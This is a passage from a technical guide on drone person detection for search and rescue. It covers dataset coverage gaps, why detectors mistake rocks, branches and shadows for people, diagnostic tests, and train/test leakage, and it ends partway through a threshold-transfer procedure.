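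Object size and crowding change along with the camera angle, so these figures don't measure the effect of an unfamiliar angle alone, though they are sometimes read that way. Most people in TinyPerson are at most 32 pixels in size, and some are only 2. Nguyen and colleagues treat low resolution, viewing angle and uneven crowding as separate difficulties. For both figures, they cite reports on drone-image competitions, where competitors normally train on the competition's own aerial images. Part of the drop may therefore remain even after training on aerial images.

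In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) help separate the causes by testing a small detector before and after training it on aerial images. The detector had already been trained on COCO and another large set of ordinary photographs. They measured AP averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers than AP50. Before the aerial training, the detector scored 60.8 on people in COCO and 10.4 on people in VisDrone. After 60 passes through VisDrone's training images, its VisDrone score rose to 21.1, closing about 11 points of the 50-point gap.

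Much of the remaining gap seems to come from object size. In an earlier trial, Farooq and colleagues trained the same type of detector on all of VisDrone's object classes, and it scored 18.4 on small objects, 40.0 on medium ones and 53.6 on large ones. The score for large objects is not far below the original detector's score on people in ordinary photographs, though it also covers cars and buses. If a detector already has aerial training and still misses tiny people, a team may gain more from extra pixels than from extra training images.

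Gaps in training coverage still matter. Training on VisDrone doubled the score on VisDrone and also on a varied set of overhead images from elsewhere, where it rose from 10.3 to 22.4. In the trail test, the detector with COCO weights, which had no aerial training, seldom found the walker from 60 m or higher.

### Detectors that take a text prompt

Open-vocabulary detectors seem to avoid the coverage problem. They learn from very large sets of images paired with text and then look for whatever the operator types, so a search team could enter "person" without labelling any drone images. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None had additional training on aerial images.

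The evaluation used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best detector, OWLv2, had an F1 of 27.6%. It found about a quarter of the objects and drew 2.2 false boxes for every correct one. LLMDet came second with 12.5%. Two fast YOLO detectors, YOLOE and YOLO-World, scored 3.9% and 2.8%.

The performance of Grounding DINO, another of the five, depended heavily on how many category names it received. Its F1 was 0.5% with all 80 names in the prompt and 7.4% when it received only the names of objects actually in the image, one at a time. Even then, with no other names to confuse it, it missed 96% of the objects. That is hard to square with Tsourveloudis's conclusion that the main obstacle is confusion between overlapping categories, such as "small car" and "passenger car". A search team that types only "person"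 would avoid that confusion but would still have missed detections.

Tsourveloudis also tried adding synonyms to the prompts, which lowered F1 from 5.9% to 5.0%. Some synonyms brought in other meanings. For example, adding "boat" to "ship" made the detector draw boxes on small leisure craft, which were not labelled as ships. Using several words for the same thing also seemed to split the detector's confidence between them.

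Putting "Aerial view of" before each object's name raised precision from 60.4% to 92.6% but cut recall from 3.9% to 2.3%, so F1 fell to 4.5%. The detector drew boxes only on the few objects that matched the whole phrase, which is probably rare in the captions it learned from. Rewording the prompt cannot fix the underlying problem, which is in the part of the network that processes the image. That part learned to recognise a car by its wheels and a building by its front, neither of which is visible from straight above, and a new prompt does not teach it what a person looks like from that angle.

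These scores may not hold for a search. The categories are mostly objects such as ships, vehicles and buildings, some of the images come from satellites, and Tsourveloudis reports no separate result for people, so the scores could be too low for a person filmed from 20 m. On the other hand, the one-name-at-a-time test used only names of objects that were in the image, so its scores leave out the false positives that a search drone's many empty frames would add.

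### From one collection to another

Even detectors trained on one set of search images can fail on another. Kim and colleagues trained a separate Faster R-CNN detector on each of six existing collections, then tested it on that collection's own test images and on ForestPersons. They also tested the three detectors trained on aerial search images on 24,209 images from a real small drone flying low, with two people standing, sitting and lying in several settings. The table gives AP50. CrowdHuman and CityPersons are ground-level collections of people in crowds and in city streets.

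| Training images | Own test images | ForestPersons | Real low-flying drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | 90.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| HERIDAL | 70.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WiSARD | 51.7 | 29.0 | 75.2 |
| COCO, people only | 82.5 | 66.9 | – |
| CrowdHuman | 74.8 | 58.8 | – |
| CityPersons | 62.5 | 15.1 | – |
| ForestPersons | 92.7 | 92.7 | 88.4 |

The ForestPersons cameras were 1.5 to 2 m above the ground, under trees. The detectors trained on aerial collections therefore lost accuracy because they had learned people from above and were tested on people seen from the side, the reverse of using a ground-trained detector on drone images. The figures do not measure how much accuracy a COCO detector would lose on images from a drone at 60 m. Training on COCO's everyday photographs prepared detectors for ForestPersons much better than training on any of the three aerial search collections, so a collection with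 "search and rescue" in its title may not suit a particular search.

Comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them across columns, because the test sets differ in difficulty. WiSARD's detector scored higher on the real drone footage than on WiSARD's own images, probably because the low-flying drone was close to its two subjects.

A detector's score on its own collection was a poor predictor of its score on others. Among the detectors trained on the three aerial collections, SARD's scored highest on its own test set and WiSARD's lowest, but WiSARD's did best on both of the other test sets. WiSARD's varied camera angles and seasons could help explain this, but it also has many times more images than SARD or HERIDAL, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. HERIDAL's detector, trained only on people seen from straight above, found almost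 nobody in ForestPersons. People in ForestPersons are also much closer to the camera, so part of the failure may come from the mismatch in pixel size that the trail test showed at 9.3 m.

Matching the viewpoint alone was not enough, since a detector trained on CityPersons, which shows people from ground level, scored only 15.1 in the forest. Kim and colleagues attribute the performance losses of detectors trained at ground level to leaves and branches in front of people and to sitting and lying poses.

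The detector trained on ForestPersons, which contains no drone images, still beat all three detectors trained on drone images when tested on the drone footage. The camera's height and angle mattered more than whether it was on a drone. Kim and colleagues then tried to make ForestPersons more like drone footage by adding motion blur and sensor noise to every training image, and AP50 on the real footage fell from 88.4 to 64.7. Most of the real frames were sharp, with strong blur only during occasional abrupt manoeuvres, so blurring every training image had removed the sharp examples that best matched the footage.

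### Changing pose or season alone

Any two collections differ in many ways at once, so cross-tests cannot show which difference lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments within ForestPersons, again measuring AP averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. In the first, they trained ten types of detector on standing people alone, then on people in all poses.

When its training images showed only standing people, YOLO11n scored 60.1 on standing people, 44.5 on sitting people and 46.0 on lying people. With all poses in training, it scored between 65 and 66 on each. Across the ten detectors, adding the other poses raised scores by 17 to 32 points on sitting people and by 15 to 33 points on lying people.

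Scores on standing people also rose, by 4 to 17 points, although the first version had already trained on all the standing examples. That gain must come from having more images or more varied backgrounds. It was about 5 points for most of the detectors, compared with about 20 for the poses that had been missing.

The second experiment varied the season. YOLO11n trained on winter images alone scored 66.9 in winter, 6.3 in summer and 1.6 in autumn. Trained on summer images alone, it scored 65.4 in both summer and autumn and 21.6 in winter. That winter score is two thirds lower, so Kim and colleagues are generous in describing the summer-trained detectors as relatively stable. With all seasons in training, the scores were 65.3 in summer, 72.8 in autumn and 68.0 in winter, so covering every season barely lowered this detector's score in any one of them.

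The winter images show bare trees and snow, so a detector trained on them was never trained to distinguish people from green undergrowth. This probably explains why performance suffered more when moving from winter to summer than the reverse. Sites and volunteers may also have differed between the seasons, because every frame in a video shares the same season, site and people. Whatever the cause, the gap is large enough that the "unknown" in the coverage table's season row is worth resolving before a flight.

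### What eight more collections added

If no single collection covers a search, the obvious remedy is to combine several. Farooq and colleagues did this in three steps, testing their detector on five sets of images after each. They first trained it on VisDrone, then added 66,849 training images from eight more aerial collections, including HERIDAL, TinyPerson and the thermal HIT-UAV. Finally, they added back COCO's images of people. The test sets included Manipal-UAV, which shows people against complex backgrounds from heights of 10 to 50 m, and FlyPose-104, the team's own set of 104 difficult images over snow, dirt, concrete, water and grass.

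| Training images | COCO people | VisDrone | Manipal-UAV | HIT-UAV, thermal | FlyPose-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-level only | 60.8 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| VisDrone added | 21.3 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| Eight aerial collections added | 22.2 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 52.5 | 22.7 |
| COCO people put back | 61.4 | 20.2 | 28.4 | 49.2 | 25.1 |

Training on the eight collections raised the average score on the aerial test sets by 6.8 points, with nearly all of the gain on thermal images. The detector's score on HIT-UAV rose from 7.1 to 52.5 because it had now trained on thermal images, including HIT-UAV's own training set. On colour images, its score rose by 2 points on Manipal-UAV, whose training images were also among the eight collections, and did not improve on VisDrone.

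FlyPose-104 gives the best indication of how the detector would perform at a new site, because none of its images came from the training collections. The detector's score on it improved by about a quarter of a point. The set has only 193 people, and a later change to the training formula alone moved the score by more than 2 points, so noise could hide a small real benefit. But this experiment gives little reason to expect that tens of thousands of extra aerial images would transform results at a new site.

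The first step, training on VisDrone, cut the score on COCO from 60.8 to 21.3. Training adjusts the same weights to fit the new images, and nothing in VisDrone keeps the network from losing what it had learned about people seen from the side. A team filling in a coverage table should therefore not count a detector's original ground-level training as coverage once someone has fine-tuned it on aerial images alone.

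Farooq and colleagues wanted the detector to keep working on ground-level images because a low-flying drone films people from nearly the same angle as an ordinary camera. Putting the COCO images back into the training data fully restored the COCO score. It lowered the score by about 3 points on thermal images and 1 on VisDrone, and raised it by 2 on FlyPose-104. The mixture also affected the detector's boxes. When someone seen from above stretched out an arm, the box often left out the arm or included a piece of background that resembled one. This matters little in a search but could matter to a program that reads gestures.

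### How far more of the same would help

More images of conditions already in the training set help, as the standing people in ForestPersons show. A team that always flies one camera over one stretch of coast should also benefit from more images of that coast. The benefit shrinks when the new images are near-copies of existing ones. Another thousand frames from HERIDAL's largest location might cover no new ground, and they would not give a team searching under trees the images it lacks.

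Nobody can fill every gap either. The nine properties in the table, with only three values each, give 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations. Detectors do not seem to need every one, because some conditions are similar enough to partly substitute for one another. In the season experiment, YOLO11n trained only on summer images did as well in autumn as in summer, though it scored about 7 points lower in autumn than the version trained on all seasons.

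*Drones4Good* (2023), a project on disaster relief, shows how a small team can choose images for variety. Its person-detection dataset has only 311 images, taken over ten years in six countries. The team chose images with different ground sampling distances, viewing angles, seasons, weather, times of day and kinds of scene, and used 259 of them for training. The test set has only 27 images, so it provides little evidence of how well this method works.

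For the forest search, the measured losses suggest starting with a few flights over similar forest, in the right season and at the planned height and angle, which would address several rows of the table at once. Volunteers should lie, sit and stand there in dull or dirty clothes, some of them partly under branches, and the drone should also film the ground before they arrive. A hundred images from each of ten such places are likely to help more than a thousand from one place.

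Wider coverage will not remove every false positive. Farooq and colleagues trained a detector on nine aerial collections and COCO, but cluttered backgrounds with unfamiliar objects still often produced false positives. Raising the threshold removed some of them, but the detector then stopped finding people in the distance.

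## Finding out why rocks, branches and shadows are labelled as people

### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, went missing on the Komado Komo trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. Hundreds of people searched for her, and over about three weeks their drone teams collected 128 photographs and 243 videos, totalling 98.9 GB. Manzini and Murphy took two frames from each second of video, which together with the photographs gave them 18,759 images. These were too many to inspect by hand, so they used two programs to select which ones to look at.

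One was an EfficientDet detector, a one-stage network trained on HERIDAL. Because the search teams needed results quickly, they ran an early version after 84 passes through the training images. It put boxes scoring above 0.5 in 1,522 images. A later version, trained for 174 passes, put boxes scoring above 0.6 in 1,377 images, about 7% of the total. Reviewers checked all of these by hand and passed four images to the searchers. None of the four seems to show a person, but each contains something odd that the reviewers could not immediately explain. Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy published their account.

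The detector drew boxes on rocks and tree branches especially often, and also on bushes and coloured lens fringes. It routinely missed searchers. Manzini and Murphy do not count the errors by type. Some of the 1,377 images may show searchers whom the detector found correctly, so 1,377 is not a count of false positives. No one knows whether Wu-Murad appears in any of the images. The detector may have missed her, or the drones may never have filmed her.

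Manzini and Murphy measured the detector's accuracy on HERIDAL only after the search had ended. Precision rose from 58.0% in the early version to 78.6% in the later one, and recall rose from 53.7% to 84.0%. The extra training had halved the share of wrong boxes on HERIDAL. But the number of Japanese images with boxes fell by only a tenth, and the higher threshold probably accounts for part of that drop.

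The second program, RX, was an anomaly detector, which marks pixels that differ from their surroundings without any model of what a person looks like. It measures how far each pixel's colour is from the image's average, allowing for the way colours normally vary together. Manzini and Murphy shrank every image to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and flagged colours that should occur in fewer than one pixel in 10,000. Even an image with perfectly regular colour variation would have about 100 such pixels, so they discarded groups of fewer than 209 pixels, and then any image with no groups left or with more than four. Reviewers checked all 5,234 remaining images and passed none to the searchers.

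The size limit may have removed people too. Shrinking a 3,840 × 2,160 frame to 1,024 × 1,024 merges about eight pixels into one, so a group of 209 pixels corresponds to about 1,650 in the original. At HERIDAL's 2 cm per pixel, that is 0.66 m² of ground, more than the roughly 0.48 m² that a person lying down covers. RX's failure to find anyone is therefore weak evidence that nobody was in those frames.

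The three runs produced a total of 8,133 images to review, though some may have appeared in more than one list. Manzini and Murphy describe the errors but did not test what caused them. At least five faults can make a detector label a rock as a person, and they need different remedies.

### A patch of the right size and contrast

In the earlier example of a drone at 117 m, a standing person covers about 12 by 7 pixels. A rock half a metre long and 30 cm wide covers the same number of pixels. If the rock also contrasts with the ground about as strongly as a person does, the detector has little information to tell them apart.

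Venkat and Anjali measured how well size and contrast alone identify people in the thermal images of HIT-UAV. Their test marked patches of 2 to 900 pixels that stood out from the surrounding area, and kept the 128 strongest in each frame. Those patches included 90.9% of the people. But when they used the same test as a detector, with a threshold that allowed 0.16 false alarms per frame, it found only 1.4% of the people, because many other things in the images also had the right size and contrast, and some stood out more than the people did.

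The patches contain more information than that. A small network given only the marked patches found 10.4% of the people at 0.19 false alarms per frame, while YOLO11n, run on the whole frame, found 54.5% at 0.14. So when a weak detector labels rocks as people, the image may still have enough pixels for a better network to tell them apart.

Shadows can pass a test of size and contrast as well. Manzini and Murphy do not list them among their detector's errors, but the geometry makes the mistake easy to imagine:

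shadow length = object height ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, a rock 60 cm high casts a shadow about 1.65 m long, close to the length of a person lying down. At 60 degrees, the shadow is only about 35 cm long.

In *Saving Lives from Above*, Bahmanyar and Merkle describe the person detector used in *Drones4Good*, the disaster-relief project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They write that many objects look very similar to people when each pixel covers a lot of ground. Yet their detector's average precision (AP), with a required overlap of 0.3, was 0.76 on coarse images, where each pixel covers more than 3 cm of ground, and 0.54 on the rest. About three quarters of the labelled people in their collection are in the coarse images, so the detector trained on far more small figures. The coarse images also contain more people each, which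 makes a high AP easier to reach. Having fewer pixels makes rocks and people harder to tell apart, but how much this harms a detector's accuracy also depends on its training data.

### Backgrounds missing from the training images

A detector learns what counts as background only from the unboxed parts of its training images. The network converts each part of an image into a list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in space. Training then adjusts a boundary until most of the people are on one side and most of the training background is on the other.

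The boundary also extends into regions with no training examples, where nothing in training controls its position. A new kind of rock can produce a point in such a region that falls on the person side. If that point is far from the boundary, the rock gets a high score. The score measures how far the point is on the person side and does not separately measure whether the network has trained on anything similar.

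Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, attribute confident boxes on unfamiliar objects to the regions without training examples, which they describe as "underconstrained". They tested detectors on two sets of 1,000 images that contained none of the objects the detectors were trained to find. One set showed objects that resembled the training classes, and the other showed very different objects as well as backgrounds with no recognisable object.

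At a threshold of 0.25, a YOLO detector trained on ordinary photographs drew 946 boxes on the similar objects and 440 on the other set. A second detector, trained on driving scenes, drew 701 and 666. All of these boxes were wrong, apart from any caused by labelling errors. The boxes on the other set matter most for searches, because they show that a detector can misfire on an image that contains nothing much like the target.

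Wu and colleagues then trained the detectors further on their original images plus about 2,000 new ones, treated entirely as background. The new images showed objects similar to the training classes and came from a different collection than the test images. False boxes fell by 66% to 87%, while accuracy on the original classes in driving scenes dropped by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence for their explanation, because training on examples near the boundary changed the scores of other objects that the network had never trained on. Hard-negative training uses the same effect to reduce false detections.

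Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, looked at where inside a network the signs that an object is unfamiliar weaken. In one example, a detector with no giraffe class labelled a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. They compared the numbers that familiar and unfamiliar objects produced at successive layers and measured how often a familiar object looked more typical than an unfamiliar one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

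For a Faster R-CNN detector trained on ordinary photographs, the result fell from 93.0% at the last layer of the general-purpose backbone to 60.2% at the first layer of the part that classifies each box, then rose to 76.9% at the class scores. The drop was smaller for a detector trained on driving scenes, from 96.3% to 84.1%. Lee and colleagues explain that the later layers only sort objects into the training classes, and that training does not push them to preserve what sets other objects apart. Some of that information may survive in a form the distance measure cannot detect.

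For a person detector, this would mean that the early layers may respond differently to a lichen-covered boulder and a hiker, while the later layers keep mainly the differences that separated hikers from the backgrounds in the training images. A boulder that shares the features that distinguished those hikers, such as a rounded outline and a pale colour, can get as high a person score as a hiker.

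Small training sets may make this worse. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) tested detectors fine-tuned on very few examples, adding images from other collections that contained no target objects to the test set. Accuracy fell with every fine-tuning method, which the paper attributes to overconfident boxes on the added images. Detectors used in searches have usually been fine-tuned on a modest set of images and are then flown over unfamiliar ground.

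None of these experiments used drone images or rocks. The smallest size group in the study by Lee and colleagues includes boxes up to 112 pixels across, and most people in search photographs are smaller than that. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) also points out that a detector may not draw a box around an unfamiliar object at all. The explanation fits the search in Japan, where a detector trained on images of Mediterranean terrain was used on images of Japanese mountains, but nobody has tested it on those images.

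Manzini and Murphy's choice of training tiles may have added to the problem. Each tile was equally likely to be a random part of a HERIDAL photograph or a part chosen because it contained a person. At least half the tiles therefore showed someone, while almost none of the Japanese images did. A network trained on that mixture may give ambiguous patches higher scores than one trained mostly on empty ground.

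Training on many images of empty ground doesn't guarantee good results. Bahmanyar and Merkle cut their training images into 32,471 tiles without people and 3,520 with people. *Drones4Good* reports 54% precision and 66% recall on their test set of 27 images, which contain 410 people. That is about 230 false positives, or eight or nine per image. The project names vegetation and disaster ruins as difficult backgrounds.

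The order of training may have contributed to the false positives. Bahmanyar and Merkle used all the tiles in the first stage, but only tiles with people in the two later ones. They argue that this does not increase false positives, because the network has already learned the backgrounds. They show examples in which the later stages removed some wrong boxes, but they do not report the number of false positives after each stage. Farooq and colleagues' detector lost much of its accuracy on ground-level photographs when it was trained on aerial ones alone, so a network could also lose some of what it had learned about empty ground during the later stages.

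### Stones with the pixel size of a person

When a drone flies lower, both people and stones take up more pixels in the image. *Drones4Good* shows an example in which the detector put boxes on stones in a very high-resolution image, and explains that stones at this resolution can look like people in coarser images.

The size of object that can cause this error follows from the ground sampling distance:

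width of look-alike = width of person × ground sampling distance in use ÷ ground sampling distance in training

Suppose a detector was trained on images with 4 cm of ground per pixel, where a person half a metre wide appears about 12 pixels wide. If the drone flies low enough for each pixel to cover 1 cm, a stone 12.5 cm wide also appears about 12 pixels wide. Most slopes have many more stones of that size than boulders half a metre wide, so the same piece of ground contains many more objects that the detector could mistake for people.

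The error can also go the other way. A typical box in HERIDAL is about 60 pixels wide, which is 1.2 m at 2 cm per pixel. At 4 cm per pixel, a bush 2.4 m wide fills a box of that size. If scale is the problem, the detector should box small stones on low flights and boulders and bushes on high ones. The team can easily check this by recording the real size of each boxed object.

Manzini and Murphy randomly resized their training photographs to between 0.7 and 1.1 times their original size. For HERIDAL, that is about 1.8 to 2.9 cm per pixel. Some of the images from Japan probably fell outside that range.

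The DLR team shrinks images that are finer than its training images. That should remove the false boxes on stones, provided enough pixels remain for the people. The evidence that scale caused those boxes is limited to one example that *Drones4Good* explains this way. The paper reports neither a count of such boxes nor a comparison with the same image after shrinking. But the geometry is simple, and anyone with a detector can test the explanation by rerunning the detector on an image at another scale.

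### Warm rocks and reflective branches

A thermal camera shows differences in the infrared radiation that reaches it. People stand out when they are warmer than the ground, but sun-heated rocks can too. Some branches look warm only because they reflect infrared radiation from elsewhere.

Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, counted these errors in a field test. In March 2017, students posing as poachers stood or sat among the trees of a Tanzanian forest reserve while a drone with a thermal camera flew over them at 70 m and 100 m. The detection program was much simpler than a modern detector. It selected pixels that were among the hottest 1% of the footage and contrasted strongly with their neighbours, then looked for connected patches between 20 and 50 cm across. At 70 m each pixel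 covered about 9 cm, so these patches were two to six pixels wide.

The table lists the flights by site and time of day. "Found" is the number of people correctly detected, and "all" is the total number of detections.

| Site and take-off time | People present | 70 m: found / all | 100 m: found / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, 07:32 | 22 | 17 / 31 | 18 / 26 |
| Site 1, 16:06 | 23 | 3 / 187 | 3 / 117 |
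| Site 1, 18:46 | 15 | 9 / 44 | 8 / 57 |
| Site 1, 19:02 | 15 | 10 / 11 | 11 / 19 |
| Site 2, 07:23 | 11 | 11 / 15 | 11 / 11 |
| Site 2, 19:12 on 22 March | 25 | 7 / 289 | 7 / 431 |
| Site 2, 19:12 on 23 March | 7 | 3 / 225 | 4 / 345 |

People accounted for 57 of the 83 detections (69%) on the two morning flights, but only 21 of the 1,290 (less than 2%) on the two evening flights at site 2. Burke and colleagues attribute the false positives to hot rocks and patches of ground, and to hot or reflective branches. The ground and rocks had absorbed heat during the day, which they can hold for hours after midday.

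Heat also caused the program to miss people. In the afternoon, the ground was about as warm as the students, so they no longer stood out, and some were cooler than the hottest 1% of the footage. The program found only 3 of 23 people. A higher temperature threshold would have removed some false positives but might also have excluded those three.

Time of day was not the only factor, since the evening flights at site 1 produced between 11 and 57 detections, far fewer than those at site 2. Burke and colleagues list hot rocks as a source of error on both evenings at site 2. They also warn against firm conclusions from so few flights. They kept no detailed weather records, and the students hid in different places each time. Jerky camera movement also made the program count some objects more than once, so the totals are higher than the number of separate objects.

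Trained detectors can use cues besides temperature, and YOLO11n's results on HIT-UAV show how much this helps. But HIT-UAV was filmed in built-up areas, and Venkat and Anjali do not sort the false alarms by type, so their results are not evidence that a modern detector can tell a person from a sun-warmed boulder on a hillside.

### What people learn from the surroundings

Reviewers in Japan rejected nearly all of the detector's boxes. Burke and colleagues also report that they could tell the program's false positives from people by eye, although they could not see some of the students either.

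The difference is partly that a person looks at more of the scene than a detector does. A 512-pixel tile at 2 cm per pixel covers a square of ground about 10 m on a side. Someone looking at the full photograph can follow a branch back to a trunk outside that tile, or notice that what looked like a person is one of a hundred similar boulders on the slope. With video, they can also watch how an object's outline changes as the drone passes. A detector usually scores each position and each frame separately. If it has already labelled 40 neighbouring rocks as people, that does not lower the score of the next rock, even though 40 people lying on a remote hillside would be very unlikely.

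Lee and colleagues note that the numbers a network computes for a box also depend on the area around it. This influence comes from sometimes misleading associations in the training images. If most people in the training images are on pale gravel trails, pale gravel may raise a detector's scores wherever it occurs. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a paper on networks that classify whole images, proposes weakening their response to local background features to reduce overconfident predictions on unfamiliar images.

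Neither field study compared people and programs fairly. Burke and colleagues had GPS positions for the students, and the reviewers in Japan had no way to check whether they had rejected a real person. Both groups could also see much more than the small patch each score was based on. People would have to judge the patch alone to show whether it contains enough information to tell a person from a rock, branch or shadow.

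### Telling the causes apart

A team can tell these causes apart with a few tests on its own images. It needs a sample of false positives and some frames in which volunteers stand, sit and lie at known positions.

The team should sort the false positives, and about 200 are enough to start with, taken at the threshold the operators use. Each object should count once. At two frames per second, a rock in view for ten seconds can produce 20 boxes, and a few such rocks would dominate the sample. The team should also look for real people among the supposed errors. Wu and colleagues checked an older test set meant to contain only objects from outside the training classes, and found that about 13% of the objects detectors had boxed belonged to those classes. In a search, the equivalent would be searchers whom nobody had labelled.

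The team sorts the remaining boxes into groups such as rocks, branches, bushes, shadows, coloured fringes and man-made objects. For each box, it notes the width in pixels, real width on the ground, score, flying height, time of day and position in the frame. A group's share of 200 boxes is accurate to within about seven percentage points. Interpreting that share requires knowing how common the objects are, because rocks will account for most of the false positives on a slope that is mostly rock. The team can estimate this by sorting 200 randomly chosen places from the same frames into the same groups. Boxes that cluster near the edges of the frame suggest a problem with the lens.

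**The team can run the detector at another scale** by resizing the frames so that each pixel covers as much ground as in the training images. If the boxes on stones disappear and the boxes on volunteers remain, scale was the cause. The team needs to check the volunteers because shrinking an image can lower every score, which removes boxes from people as well as stones. The fairest comparison sets the threshold at each scale so that the detector finds the same share of volunteers. Enlarging a coarse image adds no detail, so for high flights the team should instead fly lower over some of the boxed objects.

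Once the scale matches, the team can run the detector on two sets of 1,000 tiles without people. One set should come from the new place, and the other from photographs taken at the training locations but not used in training. If the new place produces many more false positives and has a similar amount of rock and vegetation, unfamiliar background is the likely cause.

**Repeating a flight at another time of day** can help show whether heat or shadows cause the false positives. With a thermal camera, the drone should follow the same route at dawn and in the afternoon. Boxes that appear on the same rocks only in the afternoon suggest that heat is the cause. With a colour camera, boxes that move or vanish as the sun moves suggest shadows. In *AegisBench*, low light reduced recall to zero for all three types of detector tested, so a drop in false positives at dusk may only mean that the detector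 has stopped finding anything. Having volunteers in view would show whether it can still detect people.

**People can judge the same small crops.** The team cuts out 50 false positives and 50 volunteers at the resolution the network received, after any shrinking. The two groups should be similar in pixel size so that reviewers can't tell them apart by size alone. Several people who have not seen the flights then sort the shuffled crops into people and other objects. Someone guessing would get about 50 right and rarely more than 60. The reviewers then judge the same objects again with a wide area of ground around each.

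| Reviewers' results | Likely explanation | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the small crops | The patch holds enough information, but the detector does not use it | Training images with similar backgrounds, or a better network |
| Right only with the surroundings | The answer is outside the patch | A larger area per tile, or a person who checks each box in the full frame |
| Close to guessing both times | The image does not contain the answer | A lower flight, a longer lens or another type of camera |

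In the last case, more training data will not fix the errors, because the new images would contain the same ambiguous patches. A network trained on thousands of tiny crops might pick up faint differences that people overlook, so poor results from a few reviewers are strong evidence but not proof. Still, the test takes little effort and can save a team months of labelling.

One false positive can have several causes. A rock may be warm, the size of a person and poorly covered by the training data. Resizing the image may remove the rock's detection box without changing that coverage. The team should therefore change one thing at a time and record the results for each object as well as the totals.

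Manzini and Murphy published their images, code and models, so others could sort the boxes from the Japanese search in this way. A general shortage of pixels probably doesn't explain the errors in frames filmed at a similar scale to HERIDAL, because the detector separated people from Mediterranean rocks fairly well in that dataset with the same number of pixels. Unfamiliar ground and mismatched scale are more plausible causes, and running the published model on resized frames would be a quick way to start telling them apart.

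## Testing at places and in conditions the detector has not seen

Sorting false positives explains errors after a flight, but a team also wants to know beforehand how many people the detector will find, and how many rocks it will mistake for people, on a hillside that no image dataset includes. Published scores often predict this poorly because many come from test images taken on the same flights as the training images.

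### Frames from one flight are near-copies

The drone in the earlier example flies at 117 m, and its 4K frame covers about 164 by 92 m of ground. If it moves at 5 m/s along the short side of the frame, two frames taken a second apart share about 95% of their ground, and a boulder stays in view for about 18 seconds. Saving two frames per second adds about 37 pictures of that boulder to the collection, in the same light and from nearly the same angle.

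Now suppose someone shuffles the frames and puts 80% into the training set and 20% into the test set. About 96% of test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, because both neighbours land in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Because of this overlap, which researchers call leakage, the network has already trained on labelled images of the same boulder and the same volunteer in the same jacket, and it can score well by memorising them.

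Venkat and Anjali compared two ways of splitting HIT-UAV, the thermal collection, into training and test sets. Its frame numbers form 39 unbroken runs, each with one flying height and one lighting condition, and they treated each run as one recording. The published split is leaky because all 39 recordings have frames in both the training set and the test set. On that split, a small detector of their own design found 32.7% of people with its threshold set for 0.1 false positives per frame. When they tested on recordings kept entirely out of training, it found 12.3%. It also drew more false boxes, 0.18 per frame against 0.11, so the gap would probably be wider at an equal false positive rate.

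Venkat and Anjali call the comparison exploratory, and it does not isolate the effect of leakage. Holding out whole recordings also changes which heights and lighting conditions the network trains on, so part of the drop may come from a harder task. Two other flaws would make the measured drop smaller. They chose some of the detector's settings using frames that the stricter test later used, and they used the frames' numbering to infer which recording each came from, so two "separate" recordings may show the same car park. Their detector has only 46,000 weights, and they did not run the much larger YOLO11n on the published split, so the drop for that model is unknown.

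The split behind a HIT-UAV result is worth checking. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) reports an AP50 of between 0.93 and 0.94 for a YOLOv8 detector on the published split, which tests the detector on recordings it had also seen in training.

Exact copies are a simpler form of leakage, and comparing file checksums finds them in minutes. In one repackaged release of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. Two location codes that appeared only in the test set were other names for training locations. They make no claim about other copies of HERIDAL. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found 43 duplicates, or about 1.2%, between the official training and test sets of INRIA, another aerial collection.

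Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and groups images whose fingerprints differ in at most 6 bits. When the images were split at random, 75% of test images shared a group with a training image. Splitting by group reduced this to zero. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) shows why near-copies matter: networks memorise them as well as identical images.

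*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) deliberately added leaked images to a clean split of driving images. Accuracy rose by more than 12% at each of the first two steps. When the split already leaked, adding more leaked images never raised accuracy by more than 5%. A team can test an inherited split the same way. If mixing some test frames into training hardly changes the score, the split was probably leaking already.

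Fingerprints will miss some repeated scenes in drone footage, because two frames can show the same slope from opposite ends of a flight line and look quite different as whole images. Splitting the data by place is safer. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026), which presents a collection of crowd videos, keeps all clips of the same or similar scenes in one set. It also balances the sets for difficulty and lighting, so that the test set does not contain only easy scenes.

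### Carrying a threshold to a new place

Testing whether a threshold chosen at one place still works at others takes five steps.

1. Pick a target, such as 0.5 false positives per frame.
2. Run the detector on labelled frames from a place that supplied no training images, and keep every box, however low its score.
3. Find the lowest threshold that meets the target. With 200 frames, the target allows 100 false positives, so the threshold goes just above the score of the 101st-highest false positive.
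4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Run the detector at other places and count the false positives and the people found.

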